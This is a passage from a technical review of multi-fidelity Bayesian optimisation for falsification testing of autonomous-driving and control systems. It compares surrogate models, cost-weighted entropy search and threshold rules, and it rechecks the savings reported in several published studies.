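| Prior mean 2, no runs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Prior mean 2, low-fidelity result −1 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

When failures are rare and the two simulators' results are only weakly related, a clear low-fidelity failure is probably a false alarm. More low-fidelity runs cannot strengthen that relationship. Once the low-fidelity value at a scenario is known exactly, further low-fidelity runs nearby provide no information about the gap between the simulators, and the variance stays at 0.36 or 0.91 until the search makes a high-fidelity run.

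One high-fidelity run can change the prediction a great deal. In the earlier example with a prior mean of 0 and η = 0.8, a neighbouring scenario might also score −1 in the low-fidelity simulator but pass with 0.5 in the high-fidelity one. The gap there would be 0.5 − 0.8 · (−1) = 1.3. If the gaps at the two scenarios have a correlation of 0.9, the expected gap at the original scenario becomes 1.17 and its standard deviation drops to 0.26. The predicted high-fidelity value rises to 0.37, and the probability of failure falls from 0.91 to about 0.08. If the correlation is only 0.1, because the scenarios are far apart, the probability falls only to 0.87.

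The model's advantage over search-then-replay is that a replay that turns out to be a false alarm lowers the priority of similar scenarios, whereas search-then-replay would rerun each of them.

### Fidelity as an input, and nonlinear links

A different approach is to fit one surrogate that takes the fidelity level as an extra input alongside the scenario parameters. Its kernel is usually a product,

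k((e, l), (e′, l′)) = k_input(e, e′) · k_fid(l, l′),

where l is the fidelity level. The first factor measures how similar the scenarios are and the second how similar the simulators are. There are two common versions of k_fid. A multi-task Gaussian process learns a table of covariances between simulators, so it needs no ranking of them, but with q simulators the table has q(q + 1)/2 entries to estimate. The other version treats fidelity as a number on a scale and learns a curve with only a few parameters. It needs simulators that do fall in order on one scale, which sets of simulators that differ in sensors, dynamics and traffic may not.

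Neither version needs nested data, but the product gives both simulators the same pattern of variation over scenarios, up to a scale factor. The autoregressive model is more flexible because its gap can vary over much shorter distances than the low-fidelity value, as it might when only the high-fidelity simulator includes a neural network. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022), in the main experiments of *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, used a popular formula for the numerical version that also rules out negative correlation between the simulators. An autoregressive model allows it, because η can be negative.

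Some relationships are not straight lines. Suppose a car brakes well within the limits of its tyres in most scenarios, and the two simulators agree there, but in the severe ones the tyres lose grip and the high-fidelity value drops much faster than the low-fidelity one. A single η will be too small for the severe scenarios or too large for the mild ones. Perdikaris, Raissi and colleagues (2017), in *Nonlinear information fusion algorithms for data-efficient multi-fidelity modelling*, replaced the straight line with

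ρ_H(e) = G(e, ρ_L(e)),

where G is a Gaussian process that takes the low-fidelity value as one more input. The relationship can then bend and can differ between regions of the scenario space. Perdikaris and colleagues claim that this protects against low-fidelity models with wrong trends, at about the same computational cost as the linear version, and they tested it on synthetic problems and fluid dynamics data.

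This flexibility needs more data. The method requires nested runs, and as Shahrooei and colleagues point out, it uses the low-fidelity level even when making a prediction and often assumes noise-free outputs. They kept the linear link because it is simple, but acknowledged that it is often insufficient for complex models. To learn a bend near the failure boundary, the tester also needs high-fidelity runs on both sides of the boundary, and there may be no runs on the failing side at the start of a search.

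### Where the link breaks down

Jumps in the robustness value are a problem for all these models. Dreossi and colleagues caused a jump of 36.79 by shifting the car ahead to one side in the picture. A low-fidelity simulator with perfect perception would return the same value before and after the shift, so the gap would have to account for the whole jump. If the gap's kernel has a long correlation distance, the surrogate smooths over the jump and understates its uncertainty. If the distance is short, each high-fidelity run corrects only nearby predictions, and the search needs nearly as many of these runs as it would without a second simulator.

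A link fitted to all scenarios can also be wrong near failures. In the earlier example, the low-fidelity simulator scores every pass correctly but returns +1 for the 5% of scenarios that fail with a high-fidelity score of −1. For a low-fidelity score of +1, a straight line fitted to all the results predicts a high-fidelity score of 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.42, which implies a 4% chance of failure. But about 72% of the scenarios with low-fidelity scores between 0.9 and 1.1 fail. A few high-fidelity runs among these scenarios would correct the prediction there, but the search is unlikely to make them when the predicted chance of failure is only 4%.

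Extra scenario parameters also weaken the correction. If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the gap between the simulators' results has a radial basis function kernel with a correlation length of 0.5, the correlation between the gaps at two scenarios a typical random distance apart is about 0.37 with three parameters and 0.05 with nine. A high-fidelity run at one scenario then removes about 14% of the gap's variance at the other with three parameters and 0.25% with nine. Shahrooei and colleagues varied between four and nine parameters in their 2024 experiments. *Multifidelity Information Fusion Algorithms for High-Dimensional Systems and Massive Data sets* (2017) treats having many inputs as a separate problem that needs its own methods.

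These weaknesses matter most when the low-fidelity simulator leads the search to a large region of false failures. Each high-fidelity run rules out failures in scenarios whose gaps are closely correlated with its own, but in the worked example a scenario with a gap correlation of 0.1 still had a predicted failure probability of 0.87. The search can therefore use many high-fidelity runs to rule out one false region, whereas a search without the low-fidelity results would have tested other scenarios.

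### Studies in which the cheap source made the search worse

Controlled evidence of this harm comes mainly from chemistry, process design and mathematical test functions. These studies look for the best value of a function, whereas falsification can stop at any value below zero, and none of them tests a driving system or a learned controller. But they deliberately vary the quality of the low-fidelity source and the resources it requires, so they help in judging when to expect this harm.

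In *Comparison of Multi-Fidelity Modelling Methods for Bayesian Optimization*, Tönnis, Kaven and Cramer (2025) compared five methods that use low-fidelity data against a standard Gaussian process that used only high-fidelity data. They ran each method 100 times on each of four test functions, for at most 100 steps. The table shows how many steps earlier than the standard process each method reached the target, on average (a minus sign means later). Some averages leave out failed runs, so the last column matters as much as the others.

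| Surrogate | Forrester | Rosenbrock | Rastrigin | Heterogeneous | Failed runs out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 5.8 | 10.1 | 0.3 | 8.6 | none reported |
| Learned table of covariances | 6.5 | 13.8 | −2.1 | 3.0 | at least 13 |
| Fidelity as a number | −2.4 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 24 |
| Polynomial fitted to low-fidelity data | 1.5 | 3.2 | about 0 | not given | 32 |
| Neural network fitted to low-fidelity data | −0.3 | −2.9 | −11.2 | −5.1 | 45 |

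The high-fidelity baseline reached the target in every run. The methods in the last two rows had the most failed runs. They use a curve fitted to the low-fidelity data as the prior mean for the high-fidelity function, which amounts to an autoregressive model with η fixed at 1 and no allowance for error in the curve. In some of the failed runs, the polynomial was nearly straight, which repeatedly sent the search to the edge of the input range. On the Rastrigin function, the low-fidelity versions gave poor scores to the area around the true optimum, so searches kept returning to local optima. Of the 24 failed runs that treated fidelity as a number, 23 occurred when the software could not fit the model.

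Tönnis and colleagues consider the autoregressive model the most promising of the five, and the results in the table support this. But their comparison leaves out the compute needed for the low-fidelity data that each search received in advance, which was ten points per input for each low-fidelity function. A driving scenario with nine parameters and one low-fidelity simulator would need 90 low-fidelity runs. These would take as much compute as 9 high-fidelity runs if each high-fidelity run takes 10 times the compute of a low-fidelity one, and as much as 50 if it takes 1.8 times. For comparison, the largest average saving in the table is 13.8 steps.

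In *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024) counted the use of both the low-fidelity and high-fidelity sources against the search budget. They measured the share of the budget that a multi-fidelity search saved in reaching a target that a single-fidelity search had reached, averaged over 20 starting points. They described the quality of the low-fidelity source with R², the share of the variation in the high-fidelity values that a straight-line fit to the low-fidelity values explains.

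| Problem | Cost ratio | R² | Best saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin test function | 10 | above 0.9 | 53% |
| Branin, worse source | 2 | below 0.75 | −7% |
| Park test function | 10 | above 0.9 | 33% |
| Park, worse source | 2 | below 0.75 | −11% |
| Porous materials for separating gases | 15 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Polarizability of molecules | 6 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Polarizability, worse source | 2 | 0.49 | 7% |

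The 7% in the last row came from an acquisition function based on information gain. One based on expected improvement scored −1, the value that Sabanza-Gil and colleagues assign when the multi-fidelity search never reaches the target. These pairs of rows change cost and quality together, so they cannot separate the two effects. A wider set of trials on the two test functions varied them independently, and savings shrank as cost rose or quality fell. Sources uncorrelated with the target always caused a loss.

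From these results they suggest using a second source only if it costs less than a tenth as much as the high-fidelity one and has an R² above 0.8. Neither pair of driving simulators that Sorokin and colleagues used would meet that rule, since their cost ratios were 1.8 and 4. The link in the worked example, with η = 0.8, would also fail, because its R² is 0.64. The rule is only a rough guide, though, because it comes from two test functions and three chemical problems, and the polarizability search saved 56% even though its cost ratio was 6. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, gives no thresholds and says only that low-fidelity evaluations help when they give enough information about the target for what they cost.

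Checking R² beforehand can take more computation than the search itself. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues calculated it from 100 random points evaluated at both fidelity levels, while each search had a total budget of only 30 or 50 high-fidelity evaluations. They suggested estimating R² from the initial runs of the search instead, but left that for future work. Like the correlation, R² can be high even when the low-fidelity simulator misses every failure.

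Their savings also depend on when the search stops. The figures above are for a target of 90% of the improvement that the single-fidelity search eventually achieves. On the test functions, the saving became a loss when the target was much easier or was 100%. The loss at 100% may matter less in falsification, where a tester often needs a failure but not the worst possible one. The loss on easy targets is relevant to a weak controller, because a high-fidelity search may find its failures before the low-fidelity runs have produced a net saving.

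Mikkola and colleagues show most clearly that an unreliable second source can harm a search. They searched for the maximum of the six-dimensional Hartmann function, with a second source that used a fifth as much of the search budget per query. When that source was a biased version of the same function, the multi-fidelity search converged faster than the single-fidelity one. They then replaced it with the Rosenbrock function, which has no useful relation to the target. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the multi-fidelity search never came as close to the maximum as the single-fidelity search did. They suspect that it spent too many runs learning that the sources were unrelated.

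Raising the cost of an irrelevant source did not reliably prevent wasted runs. When Mikkola and colleagues raised it to 80% of the target's cost, 82% of the budget still went to the irrelevant source under one acquisition function, and 42% under another. Dividing the value of a run by its cost therefore gives little protection if the surrogate overestimates that value.

### Limiting the damage

Mikkola and colleagues propose robust multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation, which runs a single-fidelity search alongside the multi-fidelity one. With simulators, each round works as follows.

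1. The multi-fidelity surrogate proposes a scenario and a simulator. A separate surrogate, which models only the high-fidelity simulator, proposes a scenario to run there.
2. The method checks how well the multi-fidelity surrogate can predict the high-fidelity result of the second proposal. The standard deviation must be no larger than a limit c₁.
3. It also checks that the multi-fidelity proposal offers enough information about the optimum per unit of cost, at least c₂.
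4. If both checks succeed, it runs the multi-fidelity proposal. The single-fidelity surrogate receives the predicted result of its own proposal as if it were a real one.
5. If either check fails, it runs the single-fidelity proposal in the high-fidelity simulator and gives the result to both surrogates.

The method ends with one more high-fidelity run, so the final answer is never a predicted value. Setting c₁ to zero turns the method into an ordinary single-fidelity search. In the experiments, both limits were 0.1, and all test functions were rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

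The robust method stayed close to the single-fidelity search with the irrelevant Rosenbrock source and kept much of the speedup with the informative source. It also did better than the standard methods when the second source was the exact negative of the target. However, the added robustness sometimes slowed the search. When the task was to tune a prediction program, and the low-fidelity source was very good and used a tenth as much of the budget per query, one robust version nearly matched its non-robust counterpart, but another fell behind it in the second half of the budget.

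A "no harm" theorem guarantees that, with high probability and one extra high-fidelity run, the method's final result is worse than that of the single-fidelity search by at most a bound that shrinks with c₁. The bound includes the factor d^(T+1), where d is the number of inputs and T is the number of high-fidelity runs the budget allows. For the braking example, with three parameters and a budget of ten runs, this factor is 177,147. Mikkola and colleagues say the bound is useful only in the first rounds.

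The theorem's assumptions also fit some learned systems poorly. The theorem assumes a known kernel and a smooth function, and the check against c₁ relies on the multi-fidelity surrogate's own uncertainty estimate. If the surrogate has learned from safe scenarios that the two simulators agree, its standard deviation will also be small near an undiscovered perception failure. The check then succeeds, and the single-fidelity surrogate receives a predicted pass where a high-fidelity run would have shown a failure. A rule that forces some high-fidelity runs regardless of the surrogate's predictions does not depend on that estimate, but each forced run uses budget that an accurate surrogate would have saved.

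## Choosing the simulator by information gained per unit of cost

Even with a surrogate for both simulators, a search needs a score to compare a low-fidelity run of one scenario with a high-fidelity run of another. Shahrooei and colleagues estimate how much information each possible run would give about which scenario is the worst, then divide that by the run's cost.

### Measuring information about the worst scenario

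Their acquisition function, entropy search, gives every scenario a probability of being the worst, meaning the one with the lowest high-fidelity robustness value. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = − Σ p · log₂ p.

It is 0 bits when one scenario is certainly the worst, and 1 bit when two scenarios are equally likely to be. The information gain from running scenario e in simulator i is

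α(e, i) = H(before the run) − E[ H(after the run) ].

Nobody knows the result of a run in advance, so E averages over the results that the surrogate predicts, weighted by their probability.

Suppose only two scenarios, A and B, could be the worst. B has already returned a robustness value of 0 in the high-fidelity simulator. A has not been run in either simulator, and its high-fidelity value has a predicted mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each is equally likely to be the worse one, so the entropy is 1 bit. A high-fidelity run of A would show which is worse, a gain of 1 bit. A low-fidelity run of A would leave some uncertainty. If the autoregressive link between the simulators has η = 0.8 and a gap variance of 0.36, the expected entropy after the run is about 0.62 bits, so the gain is about 0.38 bits. With η = 0.3 and a gap variance of 0.91, the gain is only about 0.04 bits.

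A high-fidelity run always gives more information, but a low-fidelity run can give more per unit of cost. With the stronger link, the search runs A in the low-fidelity simulator first if a high-fidelity run costs more than about 2.6 times as much. With the weaker link, the ratio has to exceed about 24. The emergency-braking simulators of Sorokin and colleagues had a cost ratio of 1.8, so the search would go straight to the high-fidelity simulator even with the stronger link.

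### The search step by step

The 2024 version of the method, in which Shahrooei and colleagues allow any number of simulators, works as follows.

1. Run some random scenarios in every simulator, with fewer runs at higher fidelity, and fit the surrogate to their robustness values.
2. For each pair of a scenario and a simulator, calculate the expected information gain about the worst high-fidelity scenario.
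3. Divide each gain by the cost λᵢ of a run in that simulator, and run the pair with the highest result.
4. Calculate the robustness value of the run and update the surrogate.
5. If the value is below zero, record the scenario as a counterexample, together with the simulator that produced it. Return to step 2 until the allowance of runs is gone.

The method compares information gained per unit of cost before each run, rather than switching to the high-fidelity simulator at a set point. Suppose the best available high-fidelity run would gain 0.30 bits at a cost of 20.8, and the best low-fidelity run would gain 0.05 bits at a cost of 1. The high-fidelity run scores about 0.014 bits per unit of cost and the low-fidelity run scores 0.05, so the search chooses the low-fidelity run. As low-fidelity results accumulate, further low-fidelity runs gain less because most of the remaining uncertainty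 is about the gap between the simulators. Once the best low-fidelity gain drops below about 0.014 bits, the search chooses a high-fidelity run. That run may change the surrogate enough for the search to return to low-fidelity runs.

The switch to the high-fidelity simulator depends heavily on the cost ratio. If the high-fidelity run cost only 5 times as much as the low-fidelity run, its score would be 0.06 and it would be chosen immediately.

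The method has no special step for failures. It records a low-fidelity counterexample, but this does not trigger a high-fidelity run to confirm it. Choosing by information gain can even make confirmation less likely. In the two-scenario example with the stronger link, suppose A returns −1 in the low-fidelity simulator. The probability that A is worse than B rises to 0.91, and a high-fidelity run can gain 0.44 bits. If A returns −2 instead, the probability is 0.996 and a high-fidelity run can gain only 0.04 bits. A tester would want to confirm the more severe failure first, but the score for doing so is about twelve times lower.

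Shahrooei and colleagues leave for future work an explicit strategy for switching to high fidelity, but they suggest switching once the lower-fidelity simulators no longer bring significant improvement for their cost. The present score also accounts for only the next run, and it concerns the single worst scenario, not the number of failures or the boundary of the region in which they occur.

### Where the method comes from

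In *Virtual vs. Real*, Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) had already divided the information gain from entropy search by the cost of each source. They tuned a controller for a physical cart-pole system, in which a moving cart keeps a pole upright. At each step, their method chose controller parameters and whether to test them in simulation or on the hardware, where every experiment takes time and causes wear.

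Their surrogate treats the physical result as the simulated result plus an error. This is the autoregressive model with η fixed at 1. They calculate the entropy by approximating the probabilities on a grid that is finer where the optimum is more likely to be. They report that the method found good controllers with fewer physical experiments than Bayesian optimisation on the hardware alone.

Almost the same mathematics works for falsification. Marco and colleagues searched for the controller parameters that gave the best performance. Shahrooei and colleagues instead keep the controller fixed and search for the environment parameters that make it perform worst.

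Shahrooei and colleagues say that Marco and colleagues' 2017 method is less robust when costs vary because it uses predefined costs. But Marco and colleagues define cost, which they call effort, as something a tester can measure, such as how long a simulation takes relative to an experiment. They argue that effort therefore needs no tuning, although overstating it for the simulator may lead to unnecessary physical experiments.

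Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, object that the method needs simulations throughout the physical tests, whereas carmakers normally finish simulation before they test the vehicle. To tune the six parameters of a steering controller, the researchers therefore ran all the simulations first and then used only the vehicle, with an autoregressive surrogate carrying information from the simulations over to the vehicle tests. The objection matters less in falsification with two simulators, because the tester can usually run both at any time.

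Shahrooei and colleagues (2022) described their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to use multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation for falsification, and they repeated the claim in 2024. An earlier conference talk casts doubt on it. *Falsification of cyber-physical systems through multi-fidelity stochastic optimization* (Inanlouganji, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) described a Bayesian optimiser that uses simpler, faster models to help falsify computationally demanding ones. Three of the talk's four contributors had also worked on *Continuous Simulation Optimization with Model Mismatch Using Gaussian Process Regression* (Inanlouganji, Pedrielli and colleagues, 2018), which concerns optimising computationally demanding simulations with the help of fast, inaccurate ones.

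The talk's abstract contains no results and does not explain how the optimiser chooses between models, so Shahrooei and colleagues may still have been the first to apply cost-weighted entropy search to falsification. However, the general idea is at least three years older than their paper.

### The 2022 tests

The first tests used three tasks from Gym, a collection of small benchmark environments for reinforcement learning. The tasks were a simulated cart-pole; mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill; and lunar lander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly. Shahrooei and colleagues trained a controller for each task and repeated each search with 15 random seeds.

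They made two low-fidelity versions of each simulator, one by adding random noise to the system's state and the other by rounding the state to two decimal places. They assumed a cost of 5 for a high-fidelity run and 1 for a low-fidelity run. Neither change would make a simulator five times as fast, and adding noise takes slightly more computation, so any saving is in assumed cost rather than running time.

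The last four columns of the table give the lowest robustness value that each search found, averaged over ten experiments.

| Task | Scenario parameters | Reported reduction in high-fidelity runs (noise / rounding) | Two simulators, noise | Two simulators, rounding | High fidelity only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7 | 20% / 10% | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
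| Mountain car | 5 | 24% / 12% | −0.0535 | −0.0535 | −0.0514 | −0.0418 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | 23% / 20% | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

On cart-pole, random search did almost as well as the guided searches. Failures were also very common there (Shahrooei and colleagues describe finding 20 counterexamples in 20 runs), so the task hardly tests a method meant for rare failures. On lunar lander, the search that used only the high-fidelity simulator found the most severe failure.

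The reductions in the table are hard to reconcile with a 2024 summary of the same study by Shahrooei and colleagues, which reports 3.31 times as many counterexamples for the same cost on cart-pole. Taken literally, the reductions mean that the method replaced between 10% and 24% of the high-fidelity runs with low-fidelity ones, which at a 5:1 cost ratio lowers the total cost by only 8% to 19%. With such small savings, the method would have needed to find about three times as many counterexamples per run, which is impossible if the high-fidelity search already finds one in almost every run.

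The wording of the 2022 paper does not support reading the percentages as the share of runs that remained in the high-fidelity simulator, but the summary would make more sense that way. The cost per run on cart-pole would then drop by 64% to 72%, so the same budget would allow 2.8 to 3.6 times as many runs.

The 2022 paper also reports no reruns of low-fidelity counterexamples in the high-fidelity simulator. Its counts may therefore include false alarms.

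### The 2024 tests

In their 2024 study, Shahrooei and colleagues corrected several of these weaknesses. They measured the cost ratios instead of assuming them, checked the counterexamples in the high-fidelity simulator, and added a middle-fidelity simulator. They kept cart-pole and lunar lander and replaced mountain car with three driving tasks: a motorway, a merge from a slip road and a roundabout. For each task they ran five experiments of 150 tests, with 200 iterations per test.

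The next table shows how the method divided its runs.

| Task | Cost ratio, high to middle | Cost ratio, high to low | Two simulators: high / low | Three simulators: high / middle / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2.71 | 20.81 | 23.3% / 76.7% | 23% / 27.4% / 49.6% |
| Lunar lander | 2.02 | 4.53 | 27.2% / 72.8% | 29.3% / 30.6% / 40.1% |
| Motorway | 3.75 | 14.5 | 10.6% / 89.4% | 8.6% / 18% / 73.4% |
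| Merge | 1.2 | 2.6 | 8.3% / 91.7% | 50% / 31.1% / 18.9% |
| Roundabout | 4.6 | 27.2 | 12.6% / 87.4% | 14% / 8.9% / 77.1% |

Cost alone does not explain these shares. The merge task had the smallest ratio of high-fidelity to low-fidelity cost, but the two-simulator search used high-fidelity runs least there. Adding the middle simulator raised their share from 8.3% to 50%.

The surrogate's structure may make low-fidelity runs look uninformative. With three simulators, the autoregressive model connects the low-fidelity value to the high-fidelity value only through the middle one, so a poor middle simulator can weaken the connection. For example, if the scaling constants of the two links are 0.9 and 0.3, the combined constant is 0.27, even if the low-fidelity simulator would have predicted the high-fidelity one well directly.

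The reliability figures, which give the percentage of counterexamples that also fail in the high-fidelity simulator, are consistent with this explanation.

| Task | Low fidelity only | Middle fidelity only | Two simulators | Three simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 33.6 | 36.7 | 59.3 | 63.7 |
| Lunar lander | 64.1 | 60.5 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| Motorway | 11.2 | 11.6 | 25.7 | 23.2 |
| Merge | 59.6 | 12.9 | 94.4 | 80.8 |
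| Roundabout | 18.6 | 23.4 | 66.4 | 73.9 |

On the merge task, only 12.9% of the counterexamples found in the middle-fidelity simulator were real, compared with 59.6% of those found in the low-fidelity simulator, even though the middle-fidelity simulator required more computation.

Even with adaptive allocation, about three quarters of the motorway counterexamples were false alarms. Shahrooei and colleagues suggest that the multi-fidelity surrogate becomes less accurate as the number of scenario parameters grows, and the motorway has nine. But the merge task also has nine parameters, and its two-simulator search had the highest reliability of all.

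### Checking the reported savings

Shahrooei and colleagues report that both versions of the method reduced the average cost per real counterexample in all five tasks, compared with Bayesian optimisation in the high-fidelity simulator alone. The savings given for two of the tasks need checking. They are 49.5% with three simulators and 32.4% with two for cart-pole, and 58% with three and 2.7% with two for the merge. But the paper elsewhere describes these as tasks where the three-simulator search came close to the cost of high-fidelity search, which suggests that the larger savings belong to the two-simulator version.

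The run shares and cost ratios allow a rough check. For the merge with two simulators, the average run costs 44% as much as a high-fidelity run (0.083 + 0.917/2.6). If r is this relative cost and S is the reported saving per real counterexample, the search found r/(1 − S) times as many real counterexamples as the high-fidelity search did in the same number of iterations. The table shows this ratio for each saving as printed, scaled so that the high-fidelity search equals 100.

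| Task | Cost per run, two / three simulators | Printed saving, two / three | Implied real counterexamples, two / three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 27% / 35% | 32.4% / 49.5% | 40 / 70 |
| Lunar lander | 43% / 53% | 65% / 69% | 124 / 172 |
| Motorway | 17% / 18% | 26% / 18% | 23 / 23 |
| Merge | 44% / 83% | 2.7% / 58% | 45 / 198 |
| Roundabout | 16% / 19% | 70% / 61% | 53 / 48 |

The merge figures cannot be right as printed. They imply that the three-simulator search found almost twice as many real failures as the high-fidelity search, but Shahrooei and colleagues report that the high-fidelity search found more in every task except lunar lander. Swapping the two savings gives 104 and 86, which fits much better, though 104 is still slightly too high. The paper probably prints the two savings in the wrong order, and the three-simulator search saved almost nothing on this task.

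The cart-pole case is harder to decide. As printed, the savings imply 40 and 70, which is consistent with the statement that three simulators found more counterexamples than two. If the savings are swapped, they imply 53 and 52, which narrowly contradicts that statement but fits the remark about costs approaching those of high-fidelity search. The cart-pole savings are also described as "up to" these values, so they may not be averages.

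On the motorway, the adaptive searches found fewer than a quarter as many real failures as the high-fidelity search in the same number of iterations. Their cost per failure was still lower, because 200 of their runs cost about as much as 34 to 37 high-fidelity runs. But the study measured the high-fidelity search's cost per failure over 200 runs, and a tester with the smaller budget could run only 34 to 37. The search may find failures at a different rate that early.

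Checking counterexamples could also remove the motorway saving. With a reliability of 25.7%, each real failure comes with about 2.9 false alarms, and rejecting each one takes a high-fidelity run. Shahrooei and colleagues do not state whether their costs include these reruns. If the costs exclude them, the high-fidelity search must need more than about 11 runs to find a failure for any of the 26% saving to remain. That threshold rises to about 15 runs if every real counterexample also needs a confirming run.

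### Comparison with better single-simulator searches

Standard Bayesian optimisation is a fairly weak baseline for tasks with many parameters, so Shahrooei and colleagues included two improved versions, which they ran only in the high-fidelity simulator. Ramezani and colleagues had also studied these versions for falsification.

TuRBO-1 searches only in a "trust region" around the best scenario found so far. It doubles the size of this region after several improvements in a row, halves it after several failures to improve, and restarts the search if the region becomes too small.

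πBO adds a tester's prior belief about where the worst scenario lies. It multiplies the acquisition function by the prior density raised to the power β/n, where n is the iteration and β was 0.7 in these tests. If the prior makes one scenario ten times as likely as another, the first iteration favours it by a factor of 5, but the tenth by only 1.17. Shahrooei and colleagues used a prior that puts failures near the edges of the parameter ranges.

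The adaptive method had a lower cost per real counterexample than both baselines in every task, except on the motorway, where TuRBO-1 beat the three-simulator version. TuRBO-1 found the most real counterexamples on cart-pole, the motorway and the merge, and πBO found the most on lunar lander. A tester who can do 200 high-fidelity runs would therefore often do better by improving the single-simulator search than by adding lower-fidelity simulators. A tester could also combine a trust region with a choice of simulator, but the study did not test this.

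### What the cost ratios measure

The accuracy factor in the 2024 cost ratio is the cosine similarity of the two simulators' trajectories. It treats each trajectory as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This factor multiplies the ratio of running times, so a less similar low-fidelity simulator gets a smaller cost ratio, and its runs count as more costly relative to high-fidelity ones.

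The information gain already reflects how well one simulator predicts the other, so this counts accuracy twice. If the high-fidelity simulator takes 10 times as long and the similarity is 0.6, the ratio becomes 6 instead of 10. The search would then choose a high-fidelity run that gains 0.30 bits over any low-fidelity run that gains less than 0.05 bits. If the ratio used only running time, that threshold would be 0.03 bits. The search would therefore move to the high-fidelity simulator too early.

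However, the adjustment does not exaggerate the reported savings. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the low-fidelity runs were at least as fast, relative to high-fidelity ones, as the cost ratios imply. For the same runs, the saving in simulation time should be at least as large as the reported saving, excluding the time spent calculating the acquisition function and checking counterexamples.

Cosine similarity is also a poor measure of agreement about safety because it ignores scale. Suppose the distance to another car is 8, 6, 4 and then 2 metres in one simulator, and 4, 3, 2 and then 1 metre in the other. The similarity is exactly 1, but only the second run violates a requirement to stay at least 1.5 metres away.

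The listed simulator settings do not explain the size of the ratios either. On the motorway, the high-fidelity simulator has a higher update frequency and two extra cars. These differences would make it only about 1.6 times as slow, even if computation grew with the square of the number of cars, but the ratio is 14.5. On the roundabout, the simulators differ only in the other drivers' behaviour, yet the ratio is 27.2.

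Many low-fidelity runs may be fast because the controller fails and the run ends early, when the car crashes or the pole falls. A low-fidelity run in which the controller succeeds might take nearly as long as a high-fidelity one. Shahrooei and colleagues also limited low-fidelity runs to 150 steps instead of 450 on cart-pole, and to 200 instead of 800 on lunar lander. This saves time, but a low-fidelity run then cannot show any failure that happens after the limit.

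As with the roundabout, the low-fidelity versions of the lunar lander and merge tasks change the task itself. The low-fidelity lander has no wind. In the low-fidelity merge, the other drivers keep a time gap of 1.5 seconds instead of 1 and accelerate more gently. Because Shahrooei and colleagues trained each controller in the high-fidelity version, a low-fidelity failure may only show that the controller copes badly with conditions it never encountered in training.

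A team testing a driving system would more often face the opposite arrangement, in which the fast simulator omits something the slow one computes, such as camera images. The learned controllers in the three driving tasks receive the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly, so the study does not test whether a search guided by information gain would find perception failures that appear only in the high-fidelity simulator.

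## Moving to a better simulator when the cheap one is no longer accurate enough

Before every run, Shahrooei and colleagues' search weighs the information the run would provide against the compute it would take. A threshold rule is simpler, because the search picks a scenario and then chooses its simulator by checking one number against a limit. Depending on the method, that number is the uncertainty of the low-fidelity predictions, a count of familiar states, or the predicted difference between the simulators' results.

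### Moving up once the low-fidelity predictions are precise

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, proposed a method called MF-GP-UCB, which looks for the highest value of an expensive function with the help of cheaper approximations. Falsification looks for the lowest robustness value, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. The method assumes that the two simulators' results never differ by more than a known amount ζ:

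|ρ_H(e) − ρ_L(e)| ≤ ζ for every scenario e.

Each simulator has its own Gaussian process, fitted only to its own runs, and ζ is the only connection between them. Each process gives a lower limit on the high-fidelity robustness value:

- from the low-fidelity runs: μ_L(e) − b·σ_L(e) − ζ
- from the high-fidelity runs: μ_H(e) − b·σ_H(e)

Here μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation, and b is a multiplier large enough for the limits to hold with high probability. The search then repeats four steps.

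1. For every scenario, take the higher of the two limits, since it is the more informative one.
2. Choose the scenario whose limit is lowest.
3. If b·σ_L(e) is at least a threshold γ, run the scenario in the low-fidelity simulator. Otherwise run it in the high-fidelity one.
4. Update the Gaussian process of the simulator that ran.

The table gives an example with b = 2, ζ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. There are no high-fidelity runs yet, so the limits come from the low-fidelity process.

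| Scenario | μ_L | σ_L | Lower limit | b·σ_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The search chooses A and runs it in the low-fidelity simulator, because 0.8 is above the threshold. Suppose the run returns 0.6 and reduces σ_L to 0.1. The limit for A rises to −0.1, so B now has the lowest limit. The search runs B in the high-fidelity simulator, because B's value of 0.2 is below the threshold. More low-fidelity runs of B could raise its limit only to −0.4, because ζ stays at 0.5 however precise the low-fidelity prediction becomes. Scenario C cannot fail if ζ is correct, so a falsification search could drop it.

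### Why the high-fidelity runs stay in a small region

If the search sends scenario e to the high-fidelity simulator, b·σ_L(e) must be below γ. As long as predictions are accurate to within b standard deviations, the lower limit at e is then at least ρ_L(e) − 2γ − ζ. The search chose e because it had the lowest limit of all, and the lowest limit cannot be above ρ*, the high-fidelity value of the worst scenario. Therefore

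ρ_L(e) ≤ ρ* + ζ + 2γ.

The search therefore uses the high-fidelity simulator only for scenarios whose robustness value is already fairly low in the low-fidelity simulator. Kandasamy and colleagues prove a version of this result with 3γ instead of 2γ, and their version allows a few high-fidelity runs outside the region. With ρ* = −1 and the earlier values of ζ and γ, their region contains the scenarios with a low-fidelity robustness value of up to 0.4.

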